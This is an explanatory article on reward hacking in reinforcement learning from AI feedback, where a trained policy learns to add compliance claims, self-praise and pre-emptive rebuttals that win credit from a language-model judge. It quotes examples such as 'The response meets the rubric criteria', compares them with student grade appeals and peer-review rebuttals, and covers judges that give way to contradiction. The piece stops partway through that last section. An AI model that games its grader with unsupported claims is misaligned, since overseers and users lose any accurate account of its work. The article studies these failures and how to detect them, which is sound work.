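# Models that argue with their graders in reinforcement learning from AI feedback

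## How a language model grades another during training, and what arguing with it means

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one language model scores another's answers, and the scores serve as the reward for training. The model being trained is called the policy. Whoever or whatever assigns the scores is the grader, and a grader that is a language model is called a judge. Developers use RLAIF to train skills that no simple program can check, such as giving health advice or summarising a long document.

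The policy earns reward only through the judge's verdict. Usually a better answer gets a better verdict. But the judge reads the whole answer, and some sentences can improve the verdict without improving the answer, such as a claim that every requirement is met or a reply to an objection nobody has raised. How often policies learn to do this, how much it changes scores and what prevents it are empirical questions, and the answers depend heavily on the details of the training loop.

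### One step of training

Some tasks can be graded without a model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's account of training a reasoning model, describes scoring mathematics by comparing the final answer with a known result and code by running it against test cases. DeepSeek reports that it kept neural reward models (networks trained to output a quality score) away from the reasoning tasks because it had found them open to exploitation in long training runs. General questions couldn't be scored by fixed rules, so DeepSeek used reward models for those. It added the preference rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because it had found that more steps might lead the model being trained to exploit them.

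Medicine and much of science lack that kind of check too. A reply to a patient can be accurate and still omit a crucial warning. For questions like these, *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical training loop. The policy, a small open-weight model called Qwen2.5-7B, writes 16 answers to the same question, which differ because sampling involves chance. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, scores each answer. A training algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) then compares each score with the group's average and adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. The loop then repeats with other questions.

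GRPO is the most common algorithm among the methods tabulated in Shan and Shao's *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). It learns only from differences in score between answers to the same question. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that when all the answers succeed or all fail, the scores give the algorithm nothing to learn from, and the only remaining influence on the model is a penalty for drifting from its starting version.

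The reward is also coarse. It arrives once, after the complete answer, so it does not show which of the policy's choices earned it, as Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) observe in *OPD Before RL*. In the standard form of GRPO, every word of an answer gets the same credit. If a sound derivation ends in a boast and the whole answer scores well, training makes the boast more likely along with the derivation.

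### From a rubric to a number

A judge can simply give a mark out of ten, and Gunjal and colleagues tried that as well. The more structured method hands it a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for the particular question. Wang, Shi and colleagues reproduce part of one for the question of how the pH of water depends on temperature. It gives 10 points for making clear that pure water does not keep a pH of 7 as it warms or cools, 9 for mentioning that the self-ionisation of water absorbs heat, and 4 for noting that a pH value should come with the temperature of the measurement. The judge returns true or false for each criterion, and a formula turns the verdicts into a reward:

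$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, g_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. The reward is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total positive weight. On the three criteria above, an answer that met the first and the last would earn 14/23, or about 0.61. Some rubrics also give faults negative weights. One health rubric deducts 5 points if advice on neck pain doesn't recommend professional help for worsening headaches or tingling. Enough faults can push the reward below zero. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instead gives credit for each fault avoided, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues note that with a single criterion checked by a program, the formula reduces to the rule-based reward used for mathematics.

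The weights are fixed before training, but each $g_j$ is a model's judgment and can be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often candidate judges err by comparing their verdicts with the majority vote of three frontier models on answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. GPT-5 credited a criterion that the panel rejected in 4.4% of its medical verdicts and 4.1% of its science verdicts. The figures were 10.3% and 19.8% for GPT-4o-mini, the judge in the loop described above, and 37.1% and 31.0% for the open-weight Qwen3-30B-A3B. These are shares of all verdicts, including those on criteria the answers did meet, so the false-positive rate among unmet criteria must be higher. The panel can also be wrong, though its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

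Every judge in that comparison gave undeserved credit more often than it withheld deserved credit. For the weakest judge, the first error was more than twenty times as common as the second. In many of the wrong credits that Mahmoud and colleagues later collected from training runs, the judge had credited the answer with something it never stated. An answer that claims to contain the missing content invites this error.

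### When reward and quality come apart

Reward hacking is rising reward without a rise in the quality that the reward stands for. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe it as a policy learning to exploit systematic errors in its reward signal, and list sycophancy and bragging among the results. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put the idea into symbols by splitting the judge's score $J$ into three parts:

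$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the true quality of the answer, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases, and $\epsilon$ is noise. On their definition, a policy is hacking when the average of $B$ rises over training while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays flat or falls. The training run records only $J$, so detecting this requires a reference check, a measure of correctness or quality that isn't used in training. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics problems because they had the correct answers, which they withheld from the judge and used only to measure how far its verdicts had drifted.

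Where no correct answers exist to check against, a stronger judge has to serve as the reference. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) had both the training judge and a stronger model from another family grade the policy's answers every 20 steps. It tracked, among other measures, the share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the stronger one rejected. The sign of hacking is that this share grows during training. A high share at the start proves little, because one judge may simply be more lenient than the other, but a constant difference in leniency would not make the share grow.

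### What counts as arguing with the grader

Grader-directed text is wording in an answer that serves to raise the answer's score but does nothing to accomplish the task. It is one form of reward hacking.

The simplest way to argue with a grader is the compliance claim, a statement that the answer is correct or meets the criteria, made instead of or alongside the required content. Wang, Shi and colleagues print an excerpt in which a policy, asked for a derivation in statistical physics, describes the derivation instead of giving it and adds, "The response meets the rubric criteria." Self-praise is vaguer, calling the answer thorough or insightful without claiming anything specific. Wang, Hao and colleagues treat a judge's tendency to reward self-praise as a separate bias from its preference for certain words, layouts or kindly phrases. They cite several earlier systems whose developers encountered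 self-praise or a flattering tone during ordinary training.

A pre-emptive rebuttal answers an objection the grader has not made, as in "the absence of a numerical example is not a flaw, since the question is conceptual". When the policy imitates the judge's verdict, it writes the assessment itself in the form a grader would use, perhaps ending with a statement that all steps have been verified and the solution is correct. These kinds overlap; for example, a false verdict is also a compliance claim. Separating them is useful because a judge could resist one and be misled by another.

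In the ordinary training loop, the policy cannot rebut its grader's criticism, because it writes one answer and stops before the grader responds. In the set-up of Wang, Shi and colleagues, the judge's instructions end by demanding the list of verdicts and "No explanations", so the judge gives no reasons to dispute. Kenton and colleagues' basic version works in much the same way. The judge reads the question and the visible answer and votes eight times, and the average of the votes becomes the reward. That reward affects the policy only by changing its parameters. The policy can therefore only answer objections in advance, and which ones it answers depends on what earlier scores happened to reinforce. "Arguing with the grader" loosely describes this process, which runs across thousands of answers and involves no reply to the grader within a single episode.

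Kenton and colleagues also built a version in which a critic argues against the solution and the policy writes a short rebuttal. The judge reads the solution, the critique and the rebuttal before it votes. Even then, the policy answers only the critic and never receives the judge's reasons. This is a form of debate training, which its designers intend as a defence against reward hacking.

Plenty of text that persuades a grader is legitimate. A derivation persuades because it lets the reader check the result. A stated limitation ("this holds only for dilute solutions") may well raise the score, and it should, because the reader needs to know it. The judge prompt in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), written for grading software agents, limits what counts as legitimate persuasion with the sentence "The agent's own claims of success are not evidence", so the judge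 has to look at what the agent did.

Wang, Shi and colleagues made a more detailed distinction in their instructions for a stricter judge. They classed text aimed at the evaluator and unsupported statements that the answer is complete or correct as shortcuts. They also included shortcuts that don't argue for the answer, such as plans that nobody carries out, keywords copied from a criterion, and padding. They accepted headings, summaries, completed derivations and outlines whose promised content arrives later, and they didn't count ordinary mistakes or weak prose as shortcuts either. They also warned that a self-certifying sentence "must not erase genuine evidence elsewhere", which seems right, because an answer that contains a proof deserves credit for it even if it also declares itself correct.

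### The deletion test

It can be hard to tell whether a sentence in an answer is arguing with the grader. Removing the sentence and having the same judge grade the otherwise unchanged answer again can help. If the required content is still all there but the score falls, the sentence earned credit that nothing in the answer supported, and the size of the drop measures how much. Because a judge's scores vary between gradings, both versions need to be graded several times before a small difference is meaningful.

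The test has limits. A true explanation can rightly help a grader. Suppose a long solution converts its units in the middle of a paragraph, and a closing sentence says where. Without that sentence, the judge may overlook the conversion and mark the criterion as unmet, so the score falls even though the solution deserved the credit. Somebody therefore has to check, independently of the judge, whether the content is there. The test also doesn't work on a sentence that is itself required content, such as a conclusion the rubric asks for, because removing it changes the answer. And if an answer makes the same empty claim twice, deleting one copy may not change the score.

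If deleting a boast leaves the score unchanged, that doesn't show the grading is sound either. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports an experiment that deleted the substance instead. From 1,000 answers that had received credit in training, GPT-5.5 removed everything needed to meet the target criterion and kept the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still awarded the criterion in 82.0% of the cases where it had done so before, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. Deleting the generic statements and keeping the content led to fewer lost awards, so the content did have some effect. But a judge this lenient may credit an empty answer with or without a boast, in which case deleting the boast won't change the score. The deletion test measures how much one sentence adds to the score, but not how much of the remaining score the answer deserves.

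Occasionally deletion improves the result. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) compares policies trained with different rewards on IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, such as rules about capital letters. The untrained policy ended 10 of its 541 answers with a summary or self-assessment. A policy trained with one learned rubric reward, Rubric-ARM, did so in 133, of which 56 claimed compliance outright. Its additions got in the way of the task, since it broke 63% of the rules on capitals. When the checking program also tried each answer without its first line, without its last line and without markdown emphasis, the policy's accuracy rose by 12.0 points. This is a deletion test with a program in the judge's place, and against that grader the extra text was a plain liability. (The looser check removes opening lines and formatting too, so closing claims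 account for only part of the 12 points.)

### An illustration, and what learning requires

To use invented numbers, suppose a model must explain why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. The rubric gives 5 points for the explanation, 3 for a numerical example and 2 for a practical consequence, such as longer cooking times. An answer with only the explanation earns 5 out of 10, a reward of 0.5. If the model adds the sentence "This answer explains the cause, gives a numerical example and covers the practical consequences" and the judge accepts the claim, all three criteria count as met and the reward rises to 1.0, though the reader has gained nothing. Deleting the sentence brings the reward back to 0.5, and the deletion test is meant to detect this drop.

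That answer could be one of a group of eight in which six others give only the explanation and score 0.5. The last one gives the explanation and a real numerical example, makes no claims, and scores 0.8. The group average is 0.6, so GRPO makes the six plain answers slightly less likely and the other two more likely. The answer with the real example is 0.2 above the average and the one with the empty claim is 0.4 above, so GRPO reinforces the empty claim twice as strongly. The empty claim is also easier to write, since one sentence of the same general shape would fit almost any question.

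A policy can learn to argue with its judge only if it sometimes produces such text and the judge rewards it. If no answer in the group contains the claim, GRPO has nothing to reinforce, however easily the claim would have raised the judge's score. If the claim doesn't affect the score, the answer stays at 0.5 with the others. The product of the two frequencies, called exposure, is also relevant to which weakness a policy finds first. Once every answer in a group contains the claim and earns full marks, the scores no longer differ, so they stop reinforcing the habit but don't remove it.

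The first condition is easier to satisfy than it looks. In the IFEval counts, the untrained policy made an explicit compliance claim once in 541 answers. At that rate, about one in every 34 groups of 16 answers would contain such a claim, and a training run includes thousands of groups. A policy can also learn the phrases before reinforcement learning begins. Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that their policy had been exposed to such claims in the answers of a teacher model, which was given the rubric and told to maximise the score. They suggest that training then reinforced the claims whenever the judge treated them as evidence.

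Neither condition requires intent. GRPO raises the probability of whatever appeared in the better-scoring answers, whether or not the policy represents the judge, the rubric or the idea of deceiving anyone. In the quiz experiments of *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), for example, a model earned 1 point if the judge accepted its answer to a factual question, nothing if the judge rejected it, and half a point for saying "I don't know". With an accurate grader, answering earns more on average than "I don't know" only when the model is more likely right than wrong. One judge at its default setting accepted between 70% and 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, so an answer earned 0.7 to 0.8 points on average. The models trained on its verdicts learned to answer every question.

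A policy can satisfy a judge "through whatever correlates with its preference", as *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) puts it. The paper describes a small model that was trained on a judge's ratings of its moral arguments and took on a prescriptive tone, which made it more decisive without improving its judgment. A policy can learn to write a sentence like "this response meets all the criteria" in the same way, so the sentence alone is not evidence that the policy set out to mislead.

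## People asked to change a grade: university instructors and peer reviewers

Long before language models did any grading, students asked instructors to raise their marks and researchers replied to reviewers who had criticised their papers. Unlike the policy in an ordinary training loop, these people already know the verdict when they dispute it. Records of the outcomes give some idea of how far an appeal can move a score.

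Changing a score can make it more accurate, as when a student points to a correct answer that the grader overlooked. But a grader may also give way to a student who persists, pleads or flatters without offering anything new. Graders can also make the opposite mistake and keep a score after seeing proof that it is wrong. A gradebook doesn't show whether a mark was raised because of evidence or pressure, or whether a refusal to change one was justified.

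### Grade changes at a US university

Li and Zafar's *Ask and You Shall Receive?* (2020) examines 1,341,552 letter grades that 64,857 students received at Colorado State University between 2010 and 2016. Instructors later changed 6,225 of them, or 0.46%, and 94.6% of the changes were upward. Men had a grade raised in 0.479% of their courses and women in 0.404%. The difference is only 0.075 percentage points, but it means men were 18.6% more likely than women to have a grade raised.

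Most of the difference remained when Li and Zafar compared students with similar averages who received the same initial grade in the same department. It shrank a little, to 0.057 points, when they also excluded instructors who changed more than a tenth of their grades, so a few unusually lenient instructors don't explain it. Men's grades were also lowered more often, but this was very rare, and the difference disappeared when the analysis accounted for which classes students attended.

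Instructors raised 1.49% of D grades, more than three times the average rate. Some departments require at least a C for a course to count towards a degree, and a student whose average falls below a C goes on academic probation. Students who had done better in a course than in their other classes almost never got an increase. Students probably ask when a grade disappoints them or has consequences. Their requests may still be justified, since a student with more at stake has more reason to check the marking.

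University records leave out refused requests and grade changes on exams and assignments during the semester, so they can't show how often requests succeed. Li and Zafar therefore surveyed 1,295 undergraduates and 154 instructors who had dealt with requests. The invitation to students did not mention regrades, to avoid attracting people with a grievance. About 40% of the students had asked for a regrade.

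According to the students, 65% of men's requests and 60% of women's requests during the semester led to a higher mark on a piece of work. At the end of the semester, 32% of men's requests and 31% of women's raised the final grade. Instructors remembered granting about a third of requests during the semester and 17% to 18% at the end. Part of the disagreement may come from the student survey, which collected outcomes for at most three courses per student. If every request in the remaining courses failed, the students' rates would drop to 37% during the semester and 18% at the end, close to what the instructors reported. On these figures, a request for a higher final grade succeeds between a sixth and a third of the time. Students said that only 6% of men's end-of-semester requests and 3% of women's had led to a lower grade.

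These success rates barely differ between men and women, so the surveys contain no evidence that instructors gave in more easily to men. Nearly equal shares of men and women had ever asked, but men asked in more of their classes. In the instructors' survey, men made 57.1% of the end-of-semester requests, although they made up 52.5% of the students. Li and Zafar conclude that men probably received more increases because they asked more often. A grader who treats every request alike can still give more increases to the people who ask most often. Exposure in RLAIF also depends on the number of requests multiplied by their success rate, but it counts only wrongly accepted claims, and some of these students were right.

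### What a request costs the person who makes it

Li and Zafar also ran an experiment to find out why men ask more. The 516 students in the final sample answered 20 quiz questions for money. The software then graded three randomly chosen questions unreliably, marking a correct answer wrong two times in three and an incorrect answer right one time in three, so on average a regrade was more likely to help than to hurt. Students saw the resulting score and decided whether to request a regrade at each of ten prices, from paying $3.50 to receiving $1.00. The software picked one price at random and applied the student's decision for that price.

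When asking was free or people were paid to ask, men and women asked equally often. At a price of 50 cents, 47% of men and 36% of women asked. On average, men were willing to pay 25 cents and women 5 cents. Asking more often helped men when the price was low, but at prices above a dollar, more men than women lost money. Differences in confidence, uncertainty and personality accounted for a little under half of the gap.

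Students in the experiment didn't have to persuade anyone. Those who paid for a regrade received their true score, even if it was lower. The experiment therefore measures how willing people are to ask, not how a grader responds to a good or bad argument. It does show that a small fee deters many people. Real requests involve stress rather than a fee. In the student survey, women rated the stress of asking an instructor at 5.01 on a seven-point scale, and men rated it at 3.88. Women were also more likely to say they hadn't asked because they feared embarrassment or punishment.

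### Whether the changed grades were right

This evidence doesn't show whether instructors were correcting errors or giving in. They had to record a reason for each change, and chose "instructor correction" for 59%, "entry error" for 26% and "recalculation" for 15%. But the university gave no clear instructions for choosing a reason and had no way to verify the choice, so an instructor who gave in to a persistent student could have recorded the change as a correction. If a third of requests succeed, the share that exposed real mistakes may have been a third or much lower.

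What's missing is a second opinion on the same work from someone who hasn't heard the complaint. Saygin, Pollard and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Biased Resistance to Harsh Feedback*, obtained one for 8,498 short essays in introductory economics courses. Graduate students marked the essays without knowing who had written them. After the semester, two more graders marked each essay without seeing the original score, and the researchers treated the average of all three marks as the fair one. (Because the disputed mark is part of that average, the comparison somewhat understates how harsh a harsh grader was.)

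Students contested 439 of the marks, or 5.2%, mostly ones below the fair mark. Each additional point of leniency on an essay's content lowered the chance of a contest by 1.4 percentage points. Students also contested more often when the graders disagreed about an essay. The complaints were therefore informative about the marking, and in some cases the instructor found an error.

But they also reflected the grader's apparent gender. Saygin and colleagues had attached a random name, such as Emma or Michael, to each mark, regardless of who had graded the essay. A female name made a contest about one percentage point more likely, an increase of roughly a fifth. So a complaint gives an instructor some reason to look again, but by itself it is weak evidence that the grade was wrong.

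### Replies to peer reviewers

Computer science conferences keep more detailed records of disputes, because reviewers score a paper before and after its authors reply. Typically, three or more reviewers first assess the paper independently, and the authors then answer their criticisms in a rebuttal. Reviewers can revise their scores after reading it, but by then they can usually see one another's reviews too, so a revised score may reflect those reviews more than the rebuttal.

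*Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (Gao, Eger and colleagues, 2019) analysed over 4,000 reviews and 1,227 replies from the 2018 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 70,000 reviews from two years of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. At all three meetings, most reviewers kept their scores.

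| Conference | Scores raised | Scores lowered | Scores unchanged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ACL 2018 | 6.3% | 6.4% | 87.3% |
| ICLR 2024 | 17% | 1% | 81% |
| ICLR 2025 | 23% | 1% | 75% |

At ACL, scores fell as often as they rose, and the average stayed at 3.17 on a six-point scale. At ICLR, nearly all the changes were upward. Unlike ACL, ICLR publishes the exchange, allows authors and reviewers to send several messages, and lets authors revise the paper during the discussion. ICLR authors may have supplied more evidence, or reviewers may have found it harder to refuse to raise a score in a public conversation, and the totals are consistent with either explanation.

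Gao and colleagues tried to separate the influences by training a simple statistical model to predict whether a reviewer would raise, lower or keep a score. They evaluated it using macro F1, which gives the three outcomes equal weight and equals 1 for perfect prediction. Always predicting "no change" scored 0.30, and a model that used only properties of the reply, such as its length, politeness and specificity, scored 0.34. A model that used only the reviewers' initial scores reached 0.53. Adding the replies raised this to 0.54, a statistically significant but marginal improvement.

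The most informative quantity was the distance between a reviewer's score and the average of the other reviewers' scores. Reviewers tended to move toward that average, whether they started above or below it. Gao and colleagues interpret this as conformity, a desire to agree with the group, and suggest hiding the reviews from one another to reduce it. Conformity is a likely cause, but reviewers may also be responding to evidence. A reviewer who lowers a score after reading about a flaw that a colleague found in a proof is doing the job properly.

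The ICLR data have the same ambiguity. Disagreement between reviewers narrowed by 9% to 10% after the rebuttals, and Kargaran and colleagues again found that the initial scores predicted changes best. Reviewers also made many changes, mostly increases, within an hour of the reviews' release, too soon for most authors to have replied. The researchers say they cannot attribute the convergence solely to reviewers' influence on one another, because they had no comparison group of reviewers who never saw the other reviews.

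Experiments that did control what reviewers saw have given mixed results. *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores attributed to fictitious reviewers. A randomised trial at another machine-learning conference, ICML, looked for herding during reviewers' discussions and found no evidence of it.

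### Which papers and which replies

The appeals that seemed to matter were usually for papers close to the line between acceptance and rejection. The most frequent score changes at ICLR were from 5 to 6, from 6 to 8 and from 3 to 5, on a scale that has no 4 or 7. These small changes pushed nearly 20% of the papers that had ranked in the top 30% out of it. The conference accepted about 30% of submissions, so Kargaran and colleagues estimate that rebuttals affected roughly one accepted paper in five. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) similarly found that 65.6% of half-point changes, the smallest possible on its scale, crossed a boundary that could affect the recommendation.

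This resembles the concentration of grade changes among students with a D. Reviewers may be less certain about papers in the middle, which would make them properly responsive to a good reply. They may also reserve their attention for papers where the reply could alter the decision, as Gao and colleagues suggest. (Some clustering would appear even if neither were true, because so many scores lie in the middle to begin with.)

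In about 72% of the cases in 2025 where an ICLR reviewer raised a paper's overall rating, the reviewer left the scores for soundness, presentation, contribution and their own confidence unchanged. If new evidence had convinced a reviewer that the method was sound, the soundness score might be expected to rise too. But those scales are coarse, and updating them takes effort and may not affect the decision, so this is only a hint that some increases were concessions.

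At ACL, the replies that preceded higher scores tended to cite particular lines and tables in the paper. Gao and colleagues also rated the replies to about 300 criticisms by hand. The replies they considered weak were usually polite, admitted the problem and promised vaguely to fix it, while those they considered strong gave details and often disagreed with the reviewer.

For borderline papers, reviewers were less likely to lower their scores after a reply containing a very polite sentence, but no more likely to raise them. Gao and colleagues consider even this association a weakness of the review process, because politeness has no bearing on a paper's quality. They add that filling a reply with thanks is unlikely to get a borderline paper accepted.

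Kargaran and colleagues used a language model to label the strategies in a sample of ICLR replies. Clarifications that offered evidence were associated with score increases, and vague defences with unchanged scores. But simply stating agreement or disagreement, with no support, was associated with increases almost as strongly as offering evidence was. The estimates varied considerably between repeated runs of the analysis. Kargaran and colleagues describe all their findings as correlational, and a team with strong results to report probably wrote a better paper in the first place.

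Louis, Vanleke and colleagues (2026), in *Rebuttals Move Peer-Review Scores, but Initial-Review Structure Bounds the Movement*, used the same two years of ICLR to ask how much was settled before the authors replied. They removed the scores from the reviews and had a language model, Gemini Flash 3.0, guess each score from the text. The reviewer's actual score later rose 31.9% of the time when the text sounded more favourable than the score, and 8.3% of the time when it sounded harsher. Some of the reviewers who raised their scores had apparently written a better opinion of the paper than their original score expressed, and the rebuttal gave them an occasion to make the score match the text.

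In a subset of 6,705 reviews with an actual exchange, features of the initial reviews predicted score changes with an AUC of 0.747, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding features of the exchange raised this to 0.804. The exchange contributed more than Gao and colleagues found at ACL, though the measures aren't comparable. Louis and colleagues found that most of the features that held up across a second model and a different year were signs of a failing rebuttal, and few were equally dependable signs of a successful one.

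Reviewers can also face much cruder pressure than a well-phrased reply. In November 2025, someone exploited a bug in the reviewing platform OpenReview and circulated the names of authors and reviewers for over 10,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. ICLR found that outsiders had harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. In a retrospective on that year's reviewing, the organisers describe reports of threats and collusion that left reviewers feeling pressured to change their scores. The organisers reset every score to its pre-discussion value and assigned new area chairs, the senior researchers who make recommendations on papers.

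The reset also erased changes that reviewers had made for good reasons. The new area chairs had to read the replies and judge what the outcome would have been if the discussion had continued normally. The organisers could not have distinguished earned increases from coerced ones from the scores alone.

### A trial with an obvious correction

Reviewers who keep their scores may be failing to respond to good replies, as authors often complain. One possible cause is anchoring, a tendency to adjust too little from an initial estimate. The low rate of change doesn't prove this, since many scores stayed the same because there was no argument. In the 2025 ICLR data, authors took no part in the discussion for about a third of the unchanged reviews, and reviewers took no part for about three fifths.

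Liu and colleagues tested for anchoring in a randomised controlled trial with 108 participants, all computer science PhD students or graduates with recent publications. Each reviewed the same fake paper in a video meeting. The control group saw a working animated chart in which the paper's method improved on the baseline by 0.4 points. The experimental group saw the animation frozen on its first frame, where the improvement was only 0.02. After these participants submitted their reviews, the experimenter told them that the chart had failed to load properly and asked them to refresh the page and revise their scores.

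If people anchor, the revised scores should stay below those of the control group. Liu and colleagues compared the groups by estimating the probability that a random control score exceeded a random experimental score, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference. Before the correction, the value was 0.59 for the overall score (p = 0.058) and 0.64 for the score on the paper's evaluation (p = 0.0096), so the frozen chart had made the paper look worse. After the correction, the values were 0.50 and 0.49 (p = 0.61 for both), so the study found no significant evidence of anchoring.

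The experimental group's average rose from 1.91 to 2.39 on the four-point evaluation scale, slightly above the control group's 2.35. On the ten-point overall scale, it rose from 5.52 to 5.91, below the control group's 6.04.

The trial was too small to rule out anchoring. The 95% confidence interval for the revised overall scores runs from 0.40 to 0.61, which includes the difference of 0.59 before the correction. The evaluation scores are more informative because their interval ends at 0.59, below the initial 0.64.

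The trial also made it easy for reviewers to change their minds. The fault was technical and the correction was plain, so reviewers didn't have to admit to a misreading or decide whether to forgive a careless author. Liu and colleagues designed it this way to separate anchoring from a wish to punish mistakes. A normal rebuttal comes from people who want the paper accepted, and its evidence is often incomplete. The trial suggests that reviewers can respond properly to clear evidence, but not that they usually do so when the evidence is disputed.

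### The same work with a different plea

An experiment could isolate the effect of pressure by giving graders identical work and varying only the appeal that came with it. No published experiment seems to have done this with students' requests or authors' replies. *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023) compares how often scores rose at ICLR 2022 after replies that did or didn't use certain strategies, such as politeness. But the replies concern different papers, and authors who write politely may differ in other ways from those who don't.

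In a study of workplace appraisal, *Accountability Forces in Performance Appraisal* (2002), 261 undergraduates rated a fictitious subordinate's clerical work, which was either very good or moderately poor. Before rating it, they saw a high or low self-assessment supposedly written by the subordinate. The self-assessment affected the ratings of the poor work but not of the good work. Objective information about how other people performed influenced the ratings more than the self-assessment did. *Effects of Sex on Raters' Accountability* (2003), an experiment with 130 students, also found higher ratings after a high self-assessment than after a low one.

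These self-assessments are the closest human equivalent to self-praise in a policy's answer. The grader saw them before deciding, as happens with a policy's claims, and they added nothing to the work being graded. If the pattern is general, self-praise helps the weakest work most. One reason may be that very good work has less room for a higher rating, although the explanation given for the 2002 experiment is that raters want to please the people they rate.

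A later replication supports the idea that the social situation matters. In *Effects of Feedback Accountability and Self-Rating Information on Employee Appraisals* (2007), business students rated poor work more leniently if they saw the subordinate's self-rating, and also if they expected to give the subordinate feedback. Their ratings were highest when both conditions applied. Neither had a significant effect on ratings of good work. The subordinates were fictitious and the raters were students, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect would be between a real manager and employee.

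In 2016, a software fault at a multinational financial firm stopped managers from seeing employees' self-evaluations before giving their own ratings. This was in effect a deletion test on human graders. According to Harvard Kennedy School's account of a study by Bohnet, Hauser and Kristal (2025), ratings fell that year on average and tracked the self-evaluations less closely. The self-evaluations may have reminded managers of real achievements, so the result doesn't prove that they had misled anyone. Managers also appeared to lean on the previous year's ratings instead, so hiding the self-evaluations didn't make the new ratings independent.

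### From single appeals to a training run

A judge in training is free of some of the pressures on these graders. It will never have to face a disappointed student, and nobody will threaten it or offer it a bribe. It usually doesn't see other graders' scores either. When Kenton and colleagues averaged eight votes from their judge, no vote could influence another, although all eight could share the same bias. (Whether language models give way to contradiction even without a social cost is a question for experiments on the models themselves.)

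The policy also doesn't face the deterrents that hold people back. A price of 50 cents discouraged more than half of Li and Zafar's participants from asking for a regrade, and students in real courses worry about embarrassment or a lower mark. Unless the reward penalizes length or unsupported claims, a policy loses almost nothing by adding a sentence that claims success, so it can add one to every answer.

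Repetition matters even more. An instructor who accepts one unsupported claim in twenty would give a few undeserved marks each year, and most students would never find out which phrases had worked. A GRPO run reinforces the claims that succeed, so if a judge with the same error rate accepts one wording more readily than another, training on thousands of scored answers will tend to favour that wording. Human graders have the same problem when their ratings become the reward for training a model.

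We can't infer from the modest effect of rebuttals at ACL how much a policy could gain by arguing with its grader. Gao and colleagues measured what authors achieved with one reply each, mostly without knowing what would persuade their reviewer. The result therefore depends on how well the authors argued as well as on how willing the reviewers were to change their scores. Authors would presumably do better if they could submit the same paper thousands of times to a reviewer with no memory and keep whatever phrasing raised the score.

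Like human graders, AI judges need to tell evidence from pressure, and they also risk overcorrecting. A judge that learned to distrust everything an answer claims about itself would also dismiss the true claims. Counting how often a judge changes its score would not reveal that mistake, just as counting unchanged reviews does not reveal whether reviewers were stubborn. Detecting it requires comparing the judge's scores with a reference. For human graders, the extra marks that Saygin and colleagues collected for each essay provide one.

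## Language-model judges that are contradicted or flattered, without any training

Researchers can give a language-model grader the same work many times and vary only the appeal, an experiment that seems to be missing for instructors and peer reviewers. In all but the last of the studies below, the experimenters or another model supplied the persuasive text, and no one had used training to find wording that persuades the grader.

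### The same objection, as a reply or side by side

Language models often give in when a user disagrees with them, a tendency known as sycophancy. Yet developers rely on them to choose between conflicting answers. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested whether this contrast depends on how the disagreement is presented to the model.

They drew 300 multiple-choice questions from each of five datasets, covering common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects, and had models answer them with step-by-step reasoning. For each of eight models, they picked questions on which another model had reached a different answer. The first model was right in about half of these pairs, and the other model was right in the rest. The other model's ordinary reasoning served as the challenge, so the first model faced a real disagreement rather than an argument designed to deceive it.

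In one condition, the model answered a question and then received the challenge as a user's message. In the other, it saw the question, its own earlier answer and the challenger's answer together, and had to choose the more accurate answer. Kim and Khashabi counted how often the model ended up with the challenger's answer. They also varied the amount of reasoning in the user's message and how casual its wording was. The table gives averages over the eight models.

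| Form of the challenge | All accepted | Accepted when wrong | Accepted when right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Side by side | 44% | 31% | 56% |
| User's reply, full reasoning | 56% | 45% | 66% |
| User's reply, half the reasoning | 43% | 34% | 52% |
| User's reply, answer only | 24% | 16% | 32% |
| Casual: "Are you sure?" and the answer | 54% | 43% | 65% |
| Casual: remark on where the reasoning diverged | 49% | 38% | 59% |
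| Casual: flat assertion of the answer | 85% | 76% | 93% |

Presenting the same argument as a user's reply raised the models' acceptance of it from 44% to 56%. Acceptance rose for seven of the eight models, most of all for Llama 3.3 70B, from 57% to 86%. It fell for GPT-4o-mini, from 46% to 38%. The conversational framing also made the models slightly worse at telling right challenges from wrong ones, since it raised acceptance of wrong challenges by 14 points and of right ones by 11.

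The models did respond to content, as every model accepted right challenges more often than wrong ones, whatever the form. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the reasoning in 319 of the pairs on a 25-point scale, and the challenger's reasoning was on average 0.89 points better where the model had switched and 2.58 points worse where it hadn't. But the models also accepted a wrong answer almost three times as often when it came with its full reasoning as when it came alone.

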